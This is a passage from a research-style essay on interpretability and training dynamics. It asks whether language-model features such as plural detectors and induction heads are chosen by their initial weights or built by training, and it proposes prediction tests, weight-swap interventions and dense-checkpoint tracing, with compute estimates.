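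Tang and colleagues trained replacement models with different initial weights and the original data order. They also repeated the original run with both seeds unchanged, but on 8 processors instead of 32, which changes how the computer groups and rounds its sums. They measured the models' similarity by how strongly one passed a favourite animal to another through subliminal learning. By this measure, the repeated run was only about as close to the original as a run with a different data order. Fixing both seeds therefore doesn't guarantee the same trained model, and an experiment on seeds needs repeat runs with the same seeds to show how much variation the hardware causes.

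The table shows their main results for Pythia. A student counts as successful if it names the animal with a higher probability than any control student. The gain is the increase in that probability over the student's matched control.

| What teacher and student have in common | Successful students | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
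| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Subliminal learning thus does not require shared initial weights, although in Pythia it was much stronger with them. In OLMo models with a billion parameters, sharing only the initial weights gave a median gain of 2.1 points, and sharing only the training text gave 3.4. A shared starting point also gave no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities. The Pythia result is good evidence that initial weights can have a lasting effect, but it doesn't identify any feature that carries that effect.

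### Predicting the carrier on unseen runs

Testing a predictor needs no new training. A researcher chooses a quantity that depends only on the step-0 weights, fixes the rule for turning it into a prediction, and checks the rule on trained models that were not used to choose it. The original 160-million-parameter model and its nine variants with new weights and data orders are suitable. The three faulty runs should be excluded because their training did not start from the published step-0 weights.

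The result depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose four of a model's 144 heads become induction heads, and the rule is used to pick one head in each of nine unseen runs. A random pick would be right 2.8% of the time, so the chance of two or more correct picks in nine runs is only about 2%. But if induction heads always form in the same four layers, picking at random from those layers would be right 8.3% of the time, and the chance of two or more correct picks rises to 17%. The fair comparison is therefore with other heads in the same layer.

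Beating this base rate would count against formation, but it wouldn't establish selection. Since the initial weights are random, a correlation that holds within layers shows that something about those weights affects the outcome, but the measured quantity may not be the cause. For example, a neuron with large input weights responds more strongly to everything, including plural nouns, and it may succeed because those weights are large.

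A correlation can also arise without any competition. Let a be a neuron's initial response to plurals and b the amount that training adds. If b is independent of a and varies equally between neurons, the correlation between the initial response and the final response, a + b, is

1/√2 ≈ 0.71

The initial response had no influence on what training added. It is simply still part of the total.

Failure to predict is equally inconclusive, as Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) show in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. They trained a toy transformer with three layers and one head per layer, where an induction circuit could form in layers 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 1 and 3. They varied two initial values and recorded which circuit formed.

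The initial values determined which circuit won, with very sharp boundaries between outcomes in some places. The circuit whose own parts started largest often did not win. The circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a larger value in the circuit in layers 1 and 2. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need one large value of its own and one from the circuit in layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues suggest that the second value helps indirectly, by strengthening a circuit that holds back the one in layers 1 and 3.

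Someone who tested only the obvious rule could have mistaken this selection for formation. A report of a negative result should therefore list the predictors tested and the size of effect the test could have detected. The limit √A from the crossed experiment is more general because it applies to every predictor.

Renumbering neurons and rotating the residual stream don't matter if the rule uses only relations within one model, such as a neuron's response to its own layer's input. To limit dictionary error, the outcome can be measured with a direct test on unseen plural nouns instead of an SAE entry. Redundant carriers of a feature remain a problem. The heads that perform a task can also change late in training, so the rule should be scored both when the feature first appears and at the end of training. Measuring the outcomes takes little compute, perhaps a few hours per run.

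### Moving a lead and retraining

An intervention can test whether the measured lead is the cause. Van der Wal and colleagues also think interventions may be needed to connect circuits with phases of training, because the early phases occur at about the same step in every run, which leaves little variation to study. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a precedent from later in training, where suppressing attention to grammatical relations in models that predict missing words delayed the ability that normally follows.

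For the plural detector, let u be a direction of length 1 that separates 100 plural nouns from other words at step 0, and let w be a neuron's vector of input weights. Suppose neuron 210 has the strongest initial tendency, with w·u = 0.08, and neuron 1,900 has an ordinary value of 0.02. The researcher subtracts 0.06u from neuron 210's input weights and adds 0.06u to neuron 1,900's, which swaps the two tendencies and changes nothing else. (Swapping all the weights of the two neurons would only renumber them.) The researcher then retrains with the same data order.

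Selection predicts that neuron 1,900 will now become the detector more often than after a random change, while formation predicts no difference. The random change should affect the same two neurons, have the same length (0.06, about 9% of the typical length of w), and be perpendicular to u so that it doesn't alter the tendency.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) show in *The Butterfly Effect* why this control is essential. They copied an image network, changed one copy slightly, and trained both on the same sequence of batches. Changing a single weight at step 0 made the networks diverge. The same change after 0.5% of training had much less effect.

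Kwok and colleagues could not remove the divergence by reordering the neurons to match, so the networks differed in more than the order of their neurons. A wider, shallower network and a slower increase in the learning rate reduced the divergence but did not eliminate it. The experiments that trained from scratch used image networks, but the faulty PolyPythias runs suggest that language models are also sensitive to small early disturbances.

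If moving the lead changes the detector's location, that alone means little. One random control isn't enough either, since each random change may produce a different outcome. The experiment needs many such controls, several sets of initial weights, and unchanged reruns to measure the noise.

The change must also stay within the range of ordinary random weights. Ding and colleagues greatly enlarged one frequency, and Fittschen and colleagues installed a working circuit, so neither experiment can show whether the usual small differences matter.

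Removing a candidate is a weaker test than moving its lead to another, because another candidate can take its place. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports a similar effect in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, where some induction heads became stronger as others weakened. Removal also needs more runs. If a neuron normally becomes the detector 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that it won't do so in any of 20 runs even without an intervention. It is much easier to detect a candidate going from almost never becoming the detector to becoming it in 5 of 20 runs.

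The same method could test persistence and change by giving "dogs" and "papers" the same initial embedding and checking whether the trained model still confuses them. If it distinguishes them as well as usual, training can rebuild token identity, and a match between features at step 0 and at the end of training doesn't show that the model depended on the initial version.

Renumbering and rotation are minor problems at the start because all the copies begin with nearly the same weights, but the copies may diverge later. Measuring the detector directly avoids most dictionary error here too. Running each of the four conditions (moved lead, removed lead, random change and unchanged weights) 20 times to step 10,000 would take about 5,600 processor hours.

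### Following the first thousand steps

Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, just before many features start to grow. A new run could save a checkpoint every ten steps up to step 1,000, then at wider intervals until the features have formed.

A researcher should then match features backward, starting from the finished features and looking for their precursors. They should also match forward from all the candidates at step 0 and record what happens to each, including those that disappear.

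Tracing features in only one direction through training can make their precursors look more decisive than they are. Suppose 19 of 20 plural detectors trace back to neurons that responded slightly more to plurals at initialisation. This is weaker evidence for selection than it seems if 600 neurons started with that bias, because only about 3% of them became detectors, and something else must have determined which ones did.

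Real heads show a similar asymmetry. Function-vector heads encode the task that a prompt demonstrates, such as translating words. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* found that many of them change function during training, first behaving like induction heads and then losing that behaviour. Tracing a function-vector head back through training would therefore often lead to an induction head. However, the heads that ended up as strong induction heads never developed much function-vector behaviour.

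Dense checkpoints could also show when a lead appears. Repeating the prediction test with measurements from step 10, step 20 and so on would identify the first step at which its predictions beat the base rate. If they beat it at step 0, selection is the better explanation. If they first beat it at step 400, the case counts as formation under the definition used here, even though candidates may compete from then on. Giving the lead to a different candidate at step 400 and retraining from there would test whether that later competition decides the outcome. Persistence would appear as an unbroken series of matches from step 0, and change as the same kind of series with a gradual shift in the feature's properties.

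Within one run, neurons keep their indices and neighbouring checkpoints have nearly the same axes, so permutation and rotation matter less than they do in comparisons between runs. The main difficulty is error in the SAE dictionaries, whether the SAEs are trained in a chain across checkpoints or separately. Features matched by direction also need to be compared with the cosine similarities expected by chance. Measuring neurons and heads directly avoids these problems but misses features spread over many neurons. Tracking every candidate rather than only the strongest also reveals redundant precursors.

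Training for 1,000 steps takes only about seven processor hours, and 101 sets of weights fit into roughly 32 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The analysis is more demanding, because a crosscoder for all 101 checkpoints, with as many entries as the largest one that Ge and colleagues used, would have about 15 billion parameters, nearly a hundred times as many as the model itself.
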